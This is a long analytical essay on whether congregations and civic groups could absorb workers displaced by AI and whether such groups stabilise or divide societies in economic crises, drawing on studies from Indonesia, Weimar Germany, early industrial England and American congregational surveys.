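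The surveys of countries, American cities and New Zealanders all ended by 2020, before generative AI reached the public. Since then, hundreds of millions of people have begun to use it, and American religious affiliation and prayer have barely changed. This comparison is crude, because recovery from the pandemic could hide a modest decline, but it is evidence against a large, rapid effect. People also turn to religion for moral guidance and for purpose, which a worker who has lost a career needs. Jackson and colleagues suggest that religion might endure as a moral institution because people generally dislike machines making moral decisions, but they call this an open question.

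### Sermons by machine

A congregation short of staff could use machines for more of its work, but having them preach may weaken people's religious commitment. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam, Tang, Liu and Shariff, 2023) reports three studies. The first surveyed visitors to Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot named Mindar preaches alongside human priests. The second randomly assigned people at a Taoist temple in Singapore to hear a sermon from a robot or a person. In both places people found the robot less credible, and those who had listened to it showed less commitment to their religion. In the third, an online experiment, American Christians reacted similarly to a sermon when they believed an AI had written it.

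The researchers' explanation is that a sermon persuades partly because the preacher visibly lives by it. A priest who has given up marriage or a good salary has shown belief in a way that a machine cannot. Using AI to keep the books doesn't raise this problem.

Studying Congregations' *Where AI Meets the Holy Spirit* (2026) reports a late 2025 survey of more than 7,400 American congregational leaders. About two thirds of those who answered the question said their congregation did not use generative AI. The congregations that use it most produce newsletters, graphics and minutes with it, and are also the most likely to rule it out for sermons. Use varies most with congregation size. Among congregations with 50 people or fewer at worship, 79% never use it, compared with 24% of those above 250. Small congregations use it least, though they have the fewest staff and might gain most from help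 with paperwork. Most non-users said the subject had not come up, and theological objections were rarely the reason.

### What goes first when religion declines

*The Three Stages of Religious Decline around the World* (2025), by the sociologist Jörg Stolz and colleagues, offers a broader account of decline that doesn't depend on robots. It compares older and younger adults in 111 countries and territories and finds that religion tends to weaken over generations in a set order. Young people first attend services less often than their elders, later generations also consider religion less important, and finally people stop identifying with a religion. Most African countries appear to be near the start of this transition and much of Europe near its end, although several formerly communist countries don't fit this pattern.

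If Stolz and colleagues are right, religious decline begins with attendance, the part of religion that could help displaced workers most. Lechner and Leopold found that weekly attendance protected people after job loss, and the evidence on deaths of despair also concerns attendance more than private belief. People can still report a religion on the census after their congregations have lost the members who visited the sick. The pause in American religious decline since 2020 doesn't refute the model, which describes changes over generations and predicts little about any single decade. But the model relies on comparing age groups at one time, and some young people may attend more as they grow older.

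The decline of congregations would matter less if something else had taken over their work. The University of Notre Dame reports that Giles, Hungerman and Oostrom, who studied the repeal of blue laws, cite earlier research finding that nonreligious organisations could not match the community and social services of religious ones. They leave open whether voluntary groups could have similar effects on health on a large scale. Volunteering fell during the pandemic, and less educated Americans have fewer friends than they used to, which supports a pessimistic view of secular alternatives. But secular groups have had to compete with full-time jobs for people's time, so their record doesn't prove what they could do among people with more time and a secure income.

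Congregations have also found new ways to be useful. Manito Presbyterian Church in Spokane, Washington, has lost an estimated 10% to 15% of its attenders since the pandemic, but its building now houses a youth symphony, a judo club and visiting music groups, according to FāVS News' *After 25 years of decline, US churches see attendance rebound*. A jobless person with no interest in worship could still go there for judo. Jacob's Well, another Spokane congregation, went from one outreach event a month to six.

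People also move between congregations more freely. According to Religion Watch, about 38% of American churchgoers joined their present church after the pandemic began, and 46% also attend or watch services elsewhere, though those who do are less committed. Easier movement helps newcomers start attending, but it may make it harder to notice when they stop.

### Ten million newcomers

The best evidence on how much room congregations have is the Hartford Institute for Religion Research's survey of 7,453 congregations, which Studying Congregations drew on. Median worship attendance at American congregations was 70 in 2025, down from 137 in 2000 but up from a low of 45 in 2021. The recent rise is the first in 25 years, but Hartford International University's *HIRR Report Shows First Rise in U.S. Congregation Attendance in 25 Years* (2026) attributes much of it to people changing congregations.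 The closure of failing congregations can also raise the median even if nobody new attends, according to Baptist News Global's *Median US worship attendance rebounding after pandemic*.

Suppose that AI displaced 10 million American workers, about 6% of the labour force. The 2020 U.S. Religion Census counted a little over 350,000 congregations, so an even division would give

10,000,000 ÷ 350,000 ≈ 29 people each.

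The median congregation would grow by about 40%. That would fill some small churches, but many have spare pews because their congregations were twice as large a generation ago.

Displaced workers are unlikely to divide evenly among congregations, though. The 13% of congregations with more than 250 people now have 78% of all attenders. If displaced workers followed the same pattern, each of the 45,500 large congregations would receive about 170 people and each of the rest about seven. Large congregations can afford staff to organise newcomers, but someone in a small town may have only small congregations nearby, and 40% of congregations with 50 people or fewer have lost at least a quarter of their attendance since the pandemic.

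Far fewer than 10 million people would start attending. Going by the national average, perhaps a quarter of the 10 million would already attend every week, and most people who lose their jobs do not start attending. If one in ten of the other 7.5 million joined, each congregation would gain about two people, so seating is not the main constraint.

Useful work is much scarcer. About 28 people volunteer regularly in the typical congregation of 70, based on the Hartford survey's figure of 40%. Twenty-nine newcomers would roughly double that number. The congregation would need to find 58 hours of work a week if each newcomer gave two hours, or 435 hours if each gave the 15 that Experience Corps asked of its volunteers. The larger figure is equivalent to about eleven full-time jobs. Few congregations of 70 have that much to do, and someone would have to recruit, train and supervise the volunteers.

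Secular charities could take some of the new volunteers. Ten million more would be a 13% increase on the 75.7 million Americans who already volunteer, and many charities say they are short of help. The nonprofit Points of Light wants to double the number to 150 million by 2035 with a $100 million plan, according to *Points of Light to unveil new strategy* (Gamboa, 2026). That is about $1.35 for each additional volunteer, which might pay for a website that matches people to charities but not for anyone to supervise them. In 2025 the federal government also cut thousands of AmeriCorps positions, including some that helped charities function.

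### When the givers lose their pay

Congregations are in better financial shape than their attendance suggests. Median income rose from $120,000 in 2020 to $205,000 in 2025, well ahead of inflation. One reason is electronic giving, which now accounts for 40% of contributions, up from 10%, and continues when members stay at home. But median spending rose to $199,000. Buildings, maintenance and insurance take 40% of budgets, leaving about $119,000 for staff, programmes and missions.

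Donations would fall if members lost their jobs. Assume that a congregation with median income and spending lives entirely on gifts, and that every member gives the same amount and the same share of income. Then

lost income = $205,000 × share of givers who lose their pay × share of that pay nobody replaces.

The congregation can first use its $6,000 surplus to cover part of the loss. It has to insure and heat the building no matter how many people give, so it has to make up the rest by spending less on staff, programmes and missions.

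| Givers who lose their pay | Pay replaced | Lost income | Cut to staff, programmes and missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | $10,250 | 4% |
| 10% | None | $20,500 | 12% |
| 10% | 60% | $8,200 | 2% |
| 25% | None | $51,250 | 38% |
| 25% | 60% | $20,500 | 12% |

The congregation in the fourth row might have to dismiss its only paid employee. Wilson thought joblessness weakened churches in Chicago this way, and it can happen even if every member keeps attending. Replacing 60% of lost pay would prevent most of the damage. A guaranteed income would therefore support congregations as well as households, even if the government paid churches nothing.

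The loss could be larger or smaller than the table shows. A few members usually give much more than the rest, so the budget depends on which people lose their jobs. Members who still have work may also give less out of fear. Others may give more because their neighbours are in trouble, and automatic payments will continue until somebody cancels them.

No ordinary congregation could afford to offer paid jobs instead. The job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl cost €1,092 a month for each participant, including benefits. For 29 people that comes to about €380,000 a year, far more than the median congregation's whole income.

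### What public money does to church charity

Governments would have to pay most of the cost, and the 1930s show how that can change congregations. In *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd-Out during the Great Depression* (2007), Jonathan Gruber and Daniel Hungerman studied the charitable spending of six large Christian denominations as the New Deal, President Roosevelt's programme of relief and public works, expanded across the United States. A state in deep trouble might receive more federal relief and also have poorer churches. To isolate the effect of relief, they used the political strength of each state's members of Congress, which affected how much money the state received but not how much its churches could give.

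New Deal relief reduced church charity by about 30%, which was nearly all of its decline between 1933 and 1939. But each dollar of relief displaced only about three cents of church spending. Together, these figures imply that church charity had been worth about a tenth of New Deal relief. Poor people therefore gained far more from public relief than they lost in church charity, and churches could never have met the need alone.

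The study measured money, not time or attention. A church that no longer had to feed unemployed families might have put more effort into visiting them or finding them something to do. It might also have lost touch with them, since people who came for food no longer had a reason to. The second possibility is serious because the clubs that kept their members in Marienthal were those offering practical help.

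Paying congregations directly carries a different risk, that their members will contribute less. *Beyond the Classroom* (2019), by Hungerman, Kevin Rinz and Jay Frymark, studied Catholic parishes in Milwaukee whose schools accepted government vouchers. Many of these parishes received more money from vouchers than from their worshippers, and the vouchers kept some from closing or merging, but donations fell as the voucher programme grew. Members may see less need to give when the state is paying. A parish that received public money to find roles for displaced workers might become financially secure while its own members did less. It would then be exposed, as AmeriCorps was in 2025, if a later government ended the scheme. Grants limited to costs that volunteers can't cover, such as a coordinator's wage or a minibus, would leave the congregation dependent on its members for everything else.

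## Do religious and civic groups steady a society in economic upheaval or divide it?

Congregations and clubs can calm a society in economic crisis by helping their members through it, but they can also set those members against outsiders. They seem to have done both at once in Indonesia in the late 1990s. The number of groups in a country seems to matter less than whether group membership follows the lines of conflict and whether the government works.

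Stability is easiest to judge by signs that people can count. A society becomes less stable when riots and political killings increase, when parties that want to end democracy gain members and votes, or when people lose trust in strangers and public institutions. These signs don't always appear together. A country may have few riots because its poor have given up, as some historians think happened in England during the Industrial Revolution.

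### Did Methodism save England from revolution?

Revolutions broke out across western Europe between 1789 and 1848, but not in Britain, even though machines and factories were transforming working life there. Methodism, the Protestant revival movement led by John Wesley, grew fastest in Britain during the same years. The French historian Élie Halévy argued that Methodism and the wider evangelical revival had turned the English away from revolution. He made this argument in a 1906 article and a 1912 book, which *Elie Halevy on England and the English* (Vincent, 2014) discusses.

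E. P. Thompson, a historian of the English working class, agreed that Methodism worked against revolution but had a much lower opinion of Methodism. He argued that it trained workers to accept the factory's hours and discipline, and that they turned to it reluctantly, after political defeats. Historians call this the "chiliasm of despair" (chiliasm is the belief that Christ will return to rule for a thousand years). W. R. Ward, who studied the same period, argued nearly the opposite. Hempton explains in *Evangelical revival and society* that Ward saw cottage prayer meetings and travelling preachers as religious radicalism because they weakened a state church closely allied with the gentry.

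The order of events could help decide between Halévy and Thompson. If Halévy was right, places with more chapels should have been calmer when trouble came. In Thompson's account, chapels filled after a revolt had failed, so they can't have prevented it. Eric Hobsbawm, who disputed Halévy's view in *Methodism and the Threat of Revolution in Britain*, thought Methodism and radicalism grew in roughly the same places at about the same time, which fits neither account well. He later moved closer to Thompson.

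Local records don't always make the order of events clear. *The "Chiliasm of Despair" Reconsidered* (1989) looks at the coalfields of County Durham, where miners were on strike in 1831 and 1832. Cholera reached the area during the dispute, and frightened people joined chapels. A rise in membership in those years could therefore reflect despair, fear of disease or the same energy that people put into the union.

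According to The Victorian Web, most historians reject Halévy's thesis because there were too few Methodists to have changed a whole country. Statistical work by Robert Currie, Alan Gilbert and Lee Horsley weakens this objection a little, because it shows that Protestant churches outside the Church of England drew heavily on artisans and miners in the early 19th century. These skilled workers were probably among the people best able to organise a revolt, so a small movement could have mattered more than its numbers suggest. But many Methodist miners became active in trade unions, so chapel did not make them passive.

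The Wesleyans, the main Methodist body, also looked more peaceful because they threw radicals out. Hempton describes a superintendent in Manchester who expelled 400 members in his first year, during an economic slump and political protest. Methodist leaders even expelled Sunday school pupils and teachers for wearing radical emblems. These expulsions would leave few radicals in the church even if Methodism had calmed no one. In Manchester the policy also split Methodists by class, with rich members building splendid suburban chapels while the poor worshipped in a modest one.

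Comparing villages would test Halévy's claim that Methodism helped prevent revolution in England better than studying the country as a whole, which is only one case. The Captain Swing riots of the early 1830s, in which farm labourers smashed threshing machines, would suit this comparison because they were a direct response to automation. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth found more rioting where farmers had adopted more of the machines, and less where displaced labourers could find other work. If Halévy was right, the machines should also have caused less rioting in villages that already had a chapel.

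### Koran study in the Indonesian crisis

Indonesia provides much better data. Between 1997 and 1998, the rupiah fell from 2,400 to 16,000 to the US dollar, and food prices rose by more than 150%. In *Club Goods and Group Identity*, Daniel Chen (2008) used a survey that followed 8,140 households through the crisis to test whether hardship made people more religious. He measured this mainly by whether they took part in *pengajian*, local meetings where Muslims study the Koran. Participation rose from 61% of households in August 1998 to 71% a year later.

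Poor and rich households differ in many ways besides income, so Chen used two effects of the crisis to isolate the role of financial hardship. The price of rice soared, which protected families who owned wet rice land. Government employees, whose salaries were slow to change, lost a large part of their real income. Apart from the change in their finances, neither group had any obvious reason to become more or less religious. As a check, Chen looked at owners of dry land and workers in private services, who resembled these groups but whom the crisis affected differently.

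Households were about 2% more likely to increase their Koran study for every dollar that their monthly non-food spending per person fell. This spending fell by an average of $4.70, from $7.34 before the crisis, which implies that a typical household was about 9% more likely to increase its Koran study. Families in difficulty also moved children to Islamic schools, even though these cost more than secular ones.

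Chen argues that the study groups worked as insurance. Ordinary insurance helps only people who paid in beforehand, but a religious group can help someone who becomes more active after a loss. In the model, each member gives the group a share of their income, and the group divides the total according to the share each person gave. The figures below are invented examples for one neighbour with an income of 100 and another whose income has fallen to 50.

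| Share of income given | Better-off neighbour ends with | Worse-off neighbour ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Both give 20% | 95 | 55 |
| Worse-off neighbour raises share to 40% | 93.3 | 56.7 |
| Better-off neighbour then cuts share to 10% | 96 | 54 |

Worse-off neighbours gain by becoming more committed to the group and better-off ones gain by drifting away, so the group needs a way to keep its luckier members. People told Chen that they attended partly to avoid being shamed by their neighbours. Strict religious groups try to solve the same free-rider problem with rules that demand sacrifice.

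Several results support the insurance explanation. Where people could borrow from a bank or a microfinance lender, hardship had about 80% less effect on Koran study. Hardship did not increase participation in other community activities, and families in difficulty worked slightly longer hours, so they were not studying the Koran just to fill spare time. Deaths in the family did not increase Koran study, which suggests that people wanted financial help more than comfort.

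Among households that increased their Koran study at the height of the crisis, the likelihood of needing alms or credit for basic needs fell by half within three months. It fell by 20% among households that cut back and by 5% among those that did not take part. Part of this difference may be ordinary recovery, because the households that turned to Koran study were often in the deepest trouble and had the most room to improve.

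Chen's earlier work linked the same groups to violence. Koran study, places of worship and religious schools together accounted statistically for almost all the differences in social violence during the crisis. The link between religion and violence was also stronger in regions where people had suffered more economically. This doesn't prove that study groups caused the violence, since people may turn to their own religious group because they already feel threatened by another one.

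### More mosques and churches, fewer brawls

A later study of the same country seems to contradict Chen. De Juan, Pierskalla and Vüllers (2015), in *The pacifying effects of local religious institutions*, used a 2003 census of more than 60,000 Indonesian villages, about 7% of which had seen mass fighting in the previous year. Villages with more places of worship per person were less likely to have seen such fighting. In a simulation, a village's risk of fighting falls from about 30% at the lowest density of places of worship to 1–2% at the highest.

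That range compares extremes, and the effect is much smaller in a stricter test. In the basic model, a village with twice as many places of worship per person had about 30% lower odds of fighting. When De Juan and colleagues compared villages only with others in the same district, which removes differences in local politics and history, the reduction was about 7%, though still statistically significant.

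Their explanation is that religious leaders hear about quarrels early and have the authority to settle them. In the village of Bok in 2008, for example, local leaders visited people involved in a series of demonstrations, reminded them of their religious duty to avoid violence, and got the two sides to negotiate before the police had to step in.

This works less well, or not at all, when religion divides the two sides. On the Maluku islands and in the city of Poso, Christians and Muslims fought each other from the late 1990s, and fighters used churches and mosques as headquarters. In the 14 provinces that one database covers, violence between ethnic or religious groups made up only 17% of incidents between 1990 and 2003 but caused nearly 90% of the deaths.

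Those figures help explain how both studies could be right. De Juan and colleagues gave a village brawl over land the same weight as a massacre, so their result mainly reflects common, smaller fights, which religious leaders are good at stopping. But the same mosques and churches could also help people organise for the much rarer conflicts that kill the most people. A government that judged religious groups only by the number of incidents would miss this danger.

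### Choirs, chess clubs and the Nazi Party

Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, found that Germans joined the Nazi Party at higher rates in towns with more associations per person. Many earlier writers had instead blamed the party's rise on a lack of community, which they thought made lonely people, uprooted by economic change, easy prey for Hitler. The study counted 22,127 associations in the 1920s directories of 229 German towns and cities, and compared them with a large sample of Nazi Party membership cards. Almost half the associations were sports clubs, choirs, gymnastics clubs or animal breeders' groups.

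Between 1925 and January 1933, about 35 in every 1,000 inhabitants joined the Nazi Party in German towns with more associations per person than the median, compared with about 28 in the other towns. In towns one standard deviation higher in associations per person, residents joined at least 15% faster. The link remained after Satyanath and colleagues accounted for town size and the shares of Catholics and manual workers. Unemployment in 1933 did not significantly predict how fast a town's residents joined.

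Clubs gave Nazi Party members an audience that already trusted them. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, had belonged to two gymnastics clubs since 1904. He joined the party in 1929 and recruited many new members through his clubs. Across Germany, party members recruited more successfully in towns with more clubs, especially before 1929, when most Germans did not yet know a Nazi.

The effect on votes was small in absolute terms. Towns with one standard deviation more associations gave the Nazis an extra 0.9 percentage points in 1928, when the party averaged 3.4% across the towns studied, and an extra 1.4 points in 1933, when it averaged 40%. Associations therefore helped a fringe party get started but explain little of its later support.

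Nationalist towns might simply have had more clubs, but the history of German associations makes that less likely. Many early clubs supported the democratic revolution of 1848, and towns that sent delegates to its left-wing congresses still had more associations in the 1920s. People with Nazi sympathies had not, on the whole, created this club culture. Its effect also varied greatly with the stability of the state government, as these estimates show:

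| Where the towns were | Number of towns | Extra party entry per standard deviation of club density |
|---|---|---|
| States with unstable governments | 58 | 0.44 standard deviations |
| Prussia | 119 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Other states with stable governments | 48 | −0.02 (not significant) |

A coalition of democratic parties governed Prussia from 1919 to 1932. It banned Nazi and Communist rallies, cracked down on paramilitary groups and barred Hitler from speaking there for long periods. The study can't separate the effect of this policing from the effect of people's trust in a working government. Stability does not seem to reflect voters being more democratic, since support for the democratic parties did not predict which states had stable governments.

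The study leaves out religious associations, so it can't show whether churches had the same effect. Catholics were slower to join the Nazis, but they had their own political party and good reasons to distrust German nationalists, who had long campaigned against them. A strong religious community may resist an extremist party because it has its own political leaders, rather than because its members are more tolerant.

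### Ties within groups and ties across them

The German findings challenge a long-held view of clubs as schools of democracy. Alexis de Tocqueville argued in 1835 that associations helped American democracy thrive. In *Making Democracy Work* (1993), the political scientist Robert Putnam found that Italy's regional governments performed better where civic life was stronger. Members of clubs learn to run meetings, keep promises and accept losing a vote, and Putnam thought churches were an important place to pick up such skills.

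People who belong to associations tend to be more trusting, but much of the difference exists because trusting people are more likely to join. *Generalized Trust Through Civic Engagement?* (2015), by Erik van Ingen and René Bekkers, used surveys that followed the same people over time in several countries and found that joining a group did little to make them more trusting. Clubs may still teach useful skills, but a displaced worker who distrusts strangers is unlikely to lose that distrust just by joining a choir.

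It also matters whom people learn to trust. Putnam distinguished "bonding" groups, which strengthen ties between people who are already alike, from "bridging" groups, which connect people from different backgrounds. Gaduh (2012), in *Uniter or Divider?*, found that Indonesians who were more religious trusted people in their own circles more and favoured their own group, but were less tolerant of other religions. Such a community would look healthier in a survey that asked only about trust in neighbours than in one that asked about people of another faith.

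In Germany, both bridging and bonding groups helped the Nazis, although Putnam expected bridging groups to do only good. Satyanath and colleagues counted chess clubs as bridging because anyone who liked chess could join. But a chess club can bring clerks and craftsmen together without connecting the groups that an extremist party wants to set against each other. The club may even help the party reach people from several classes.

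Ashutosh Varshney compared six Indian cities and found that in the peaceful ones, Hindus and Muslims belonged to the same trade unions and business associations. These organisations could counter stereotypes and calm tensions, and politicians had less to gain from stirring up hatred. Six cities are too few to establish that shared membership prevents violence, and peace may have made it easier for such organisations to survive.

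The example is worrying for a society that loses many jobs, because unions and business associations depend on work. People rarely choose their colleagues, whereas they choose a congregation or club partly because they like its members. If automation closed a workplace and its former employees spent more time in their separate churches, mosques and clubs, they might each have as much company as before, but the town could lose its main ties across groups.

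### Do religious people want less public insurance?

Religious groups could also affect stability through their members' votes. If a congregation looks after people who lose their jobs, its members may see less need for the government to do so. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage made this argument in *Religion and Preferences for Social Insurance* (2006). Their survey data fitted this prediction, and more religious countries tended to spend less on welfare.

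In Latin America and the Caribbean, by contrast, *Religion as an Unemployment Insurance and the Basis of Support* found that religious people were more supportive of public social policy than non-religious people, although their religion seemed to buffer them against job loss. So people can value both religious and public protection. Catholic teaching on duties to the poor may partly explain this, as may weaker public safety nets, but the result does not show which does.

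Chen's findings on credit partly support Scheve and Stasavage, because they suggest that religious and secular insurance can replace each other. But Chen found that people rely less on religion when they have other help, which does not show that religious people oppose such help. A congregation's politics may depend more on its teaching and party loyalties than on how well it insures its members.

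Congregations could not afford to replace public relief. If members of strong congregations voted against a guaranteed income, they might cope reasonably well themselves while people outside any group had nothing to fall back on. That could create resentment between members and outsiders, even if each congregation were generous to its own poor.

### How workers react politically to AI

Researchers have linked earlier waves of automation to support for right-wing populist parties, and welfare payments do not seem to have prevented this support. One explanation is that the payments replace wages but not status or purpose. Jacobs tested a version of this idea in the four-country survey by comparing workers who care most about pay with workers in the other three profiles.

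On average, workers who cared most about pay were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on their country's politics. The table shows that fear for one's own job had a surprising effect. The first two columns of figures are in standard deviations, and higher numbers mean more pessimism.

| What workers value most | Average pessimism about AI's effect on politics | Change with a stronger expectation that AI will replace their own job | Share of those expecting replacement who think AI will be good for work in their industry |
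|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +0.19 | −0.08 | 23% |
| Purpose | −0.02 | −0.19 | 44% |
| Community | −0.03 | −0.22 | 48% |
| Status | −0.16 | −0.30 | 54% |

In Jacobs's study, workers who thought AI would replace them were less pessimistic about politics, probably because many also expected it to bring new work to their industry. People who expected AI to harm jobs across their industry were much more pessimistic, and pessimism rose most sharply among workers who valued something other than pay. Among those who expected severe harm, it reached 0.98 standard deviations for workers who valued purpose and 0.96 for those who valued community, compared with 0.84 for those who valued pay.

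The difference in reaction is real but modest, and pessimism does not necessarily lead to unrest. Across the four countries, expecting to lose one's job to AI was not significantly linked to voting for populist parties in any group. In the United Kingdom, people who expected AI to harm their industry were more likely to call the political and economic system "rigged", and this link was clearest among those who valued status or purpose. All these answers come from a single survey, so a gloomy view of politics may have made people gloomier about AI.

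Workers seem to react more to the fate of their whole industry than to their own, which is the most relevant result for congregations and clubs. A nurse who expects to find another hospital job has less to be angry about than one who thinks nursing itself is ending. Because the grievance concerns a whole occupation, comforting people one at a time may do little to calm political anger over automation. Former nurses might organise around that grievance, as the Durham miners did around theirs, and a congregation could either support them or ask them to be patient.

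### Churches begin to argue about AI

By 2026, religious leaders were taking different positions on AI. Pope Leo XIV had made the dignity of workers central to the Catholic response, while some Protestant teachers were more enthusiastic about the technology. Colton Bernasol's *The price of AI's techno-religious promises* (The Christian Century, September 2026) describes a lecture promoting AI to scholars of religion at a prestigious seminary on the American East Coast. During the lecture, the chatbot picked up its own voice from the room's speakers and broke down. An audience member defended the lecturer, saying that AI would let everyone become a manager instead of an employee.

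Bernasol objects that such hopes give a religious gloss to an economy that sacrifices workers. One opinion column can't show how common either view is among clergy. Most American congregations were not using AI by late 2025, and there was little sign of a mass religious movement for or against it.

If layoffs spread, churches may have to choose between siding with employers and taking up the cause of displaced workers, as the Wesleyans had to choose how to treat radicals. A church that sided with employers could lose its displaced members to angrier groups. Taking up their cause could give them a peaceful way to protest, but it might also alienate members who still had good jobs, some of whom pay for much of the church's work.

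### When groups calm and when they inflame

The best evidence suggests that government stability makes the difference. In Germany, similar clubs faced the same party and the same national crisis, but they helped the Nazis mainly in states with unstable governments. This comparison is more informative than one between countries, which differ in far more ways. It suggests that a government preparing for mass job loss should worry less about people joining groups than about whether it can keep order, pay benefits on time and hold fair elections.

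Access to other help probably matters too, though the evidence is less direct. Access to credit greatly weakened the link between hardship and Koran study in Indonesia, and religion was more strongly linked to violence where hardship was worse. Chen infers that public insurance could make religious extremism less likely. The inference is reasonable, but a guaranteed income might also give people more time for politics, including violent politics.

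The danger is greatest when the two sides of a conflict belong to different groups. Indonesian clergy could settle a quarrel over land because both sides respected them, but a priest had no such authority over Muslims in Maluku. Automation could set one religion against another, though only indirectly, if one community held most of the jobs that disappeared, or if people came to see their taxes as supporting another community's way of life, as many Israelis already do.

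Uneven job loss makes this more likely, because it would divide people into those who still earn and those who live on benefits. Where congregations and clubs already differ by education and class, that division could run between them. A church, a mosque and a union branch would give people ties across such lines if they ran one food bank together rather than separate ones for their own members. None of these studies tested whether such joint projects reduce unrest when jobs disappear, but a city facing large layoffs could try them in some districts before others and compare the results.
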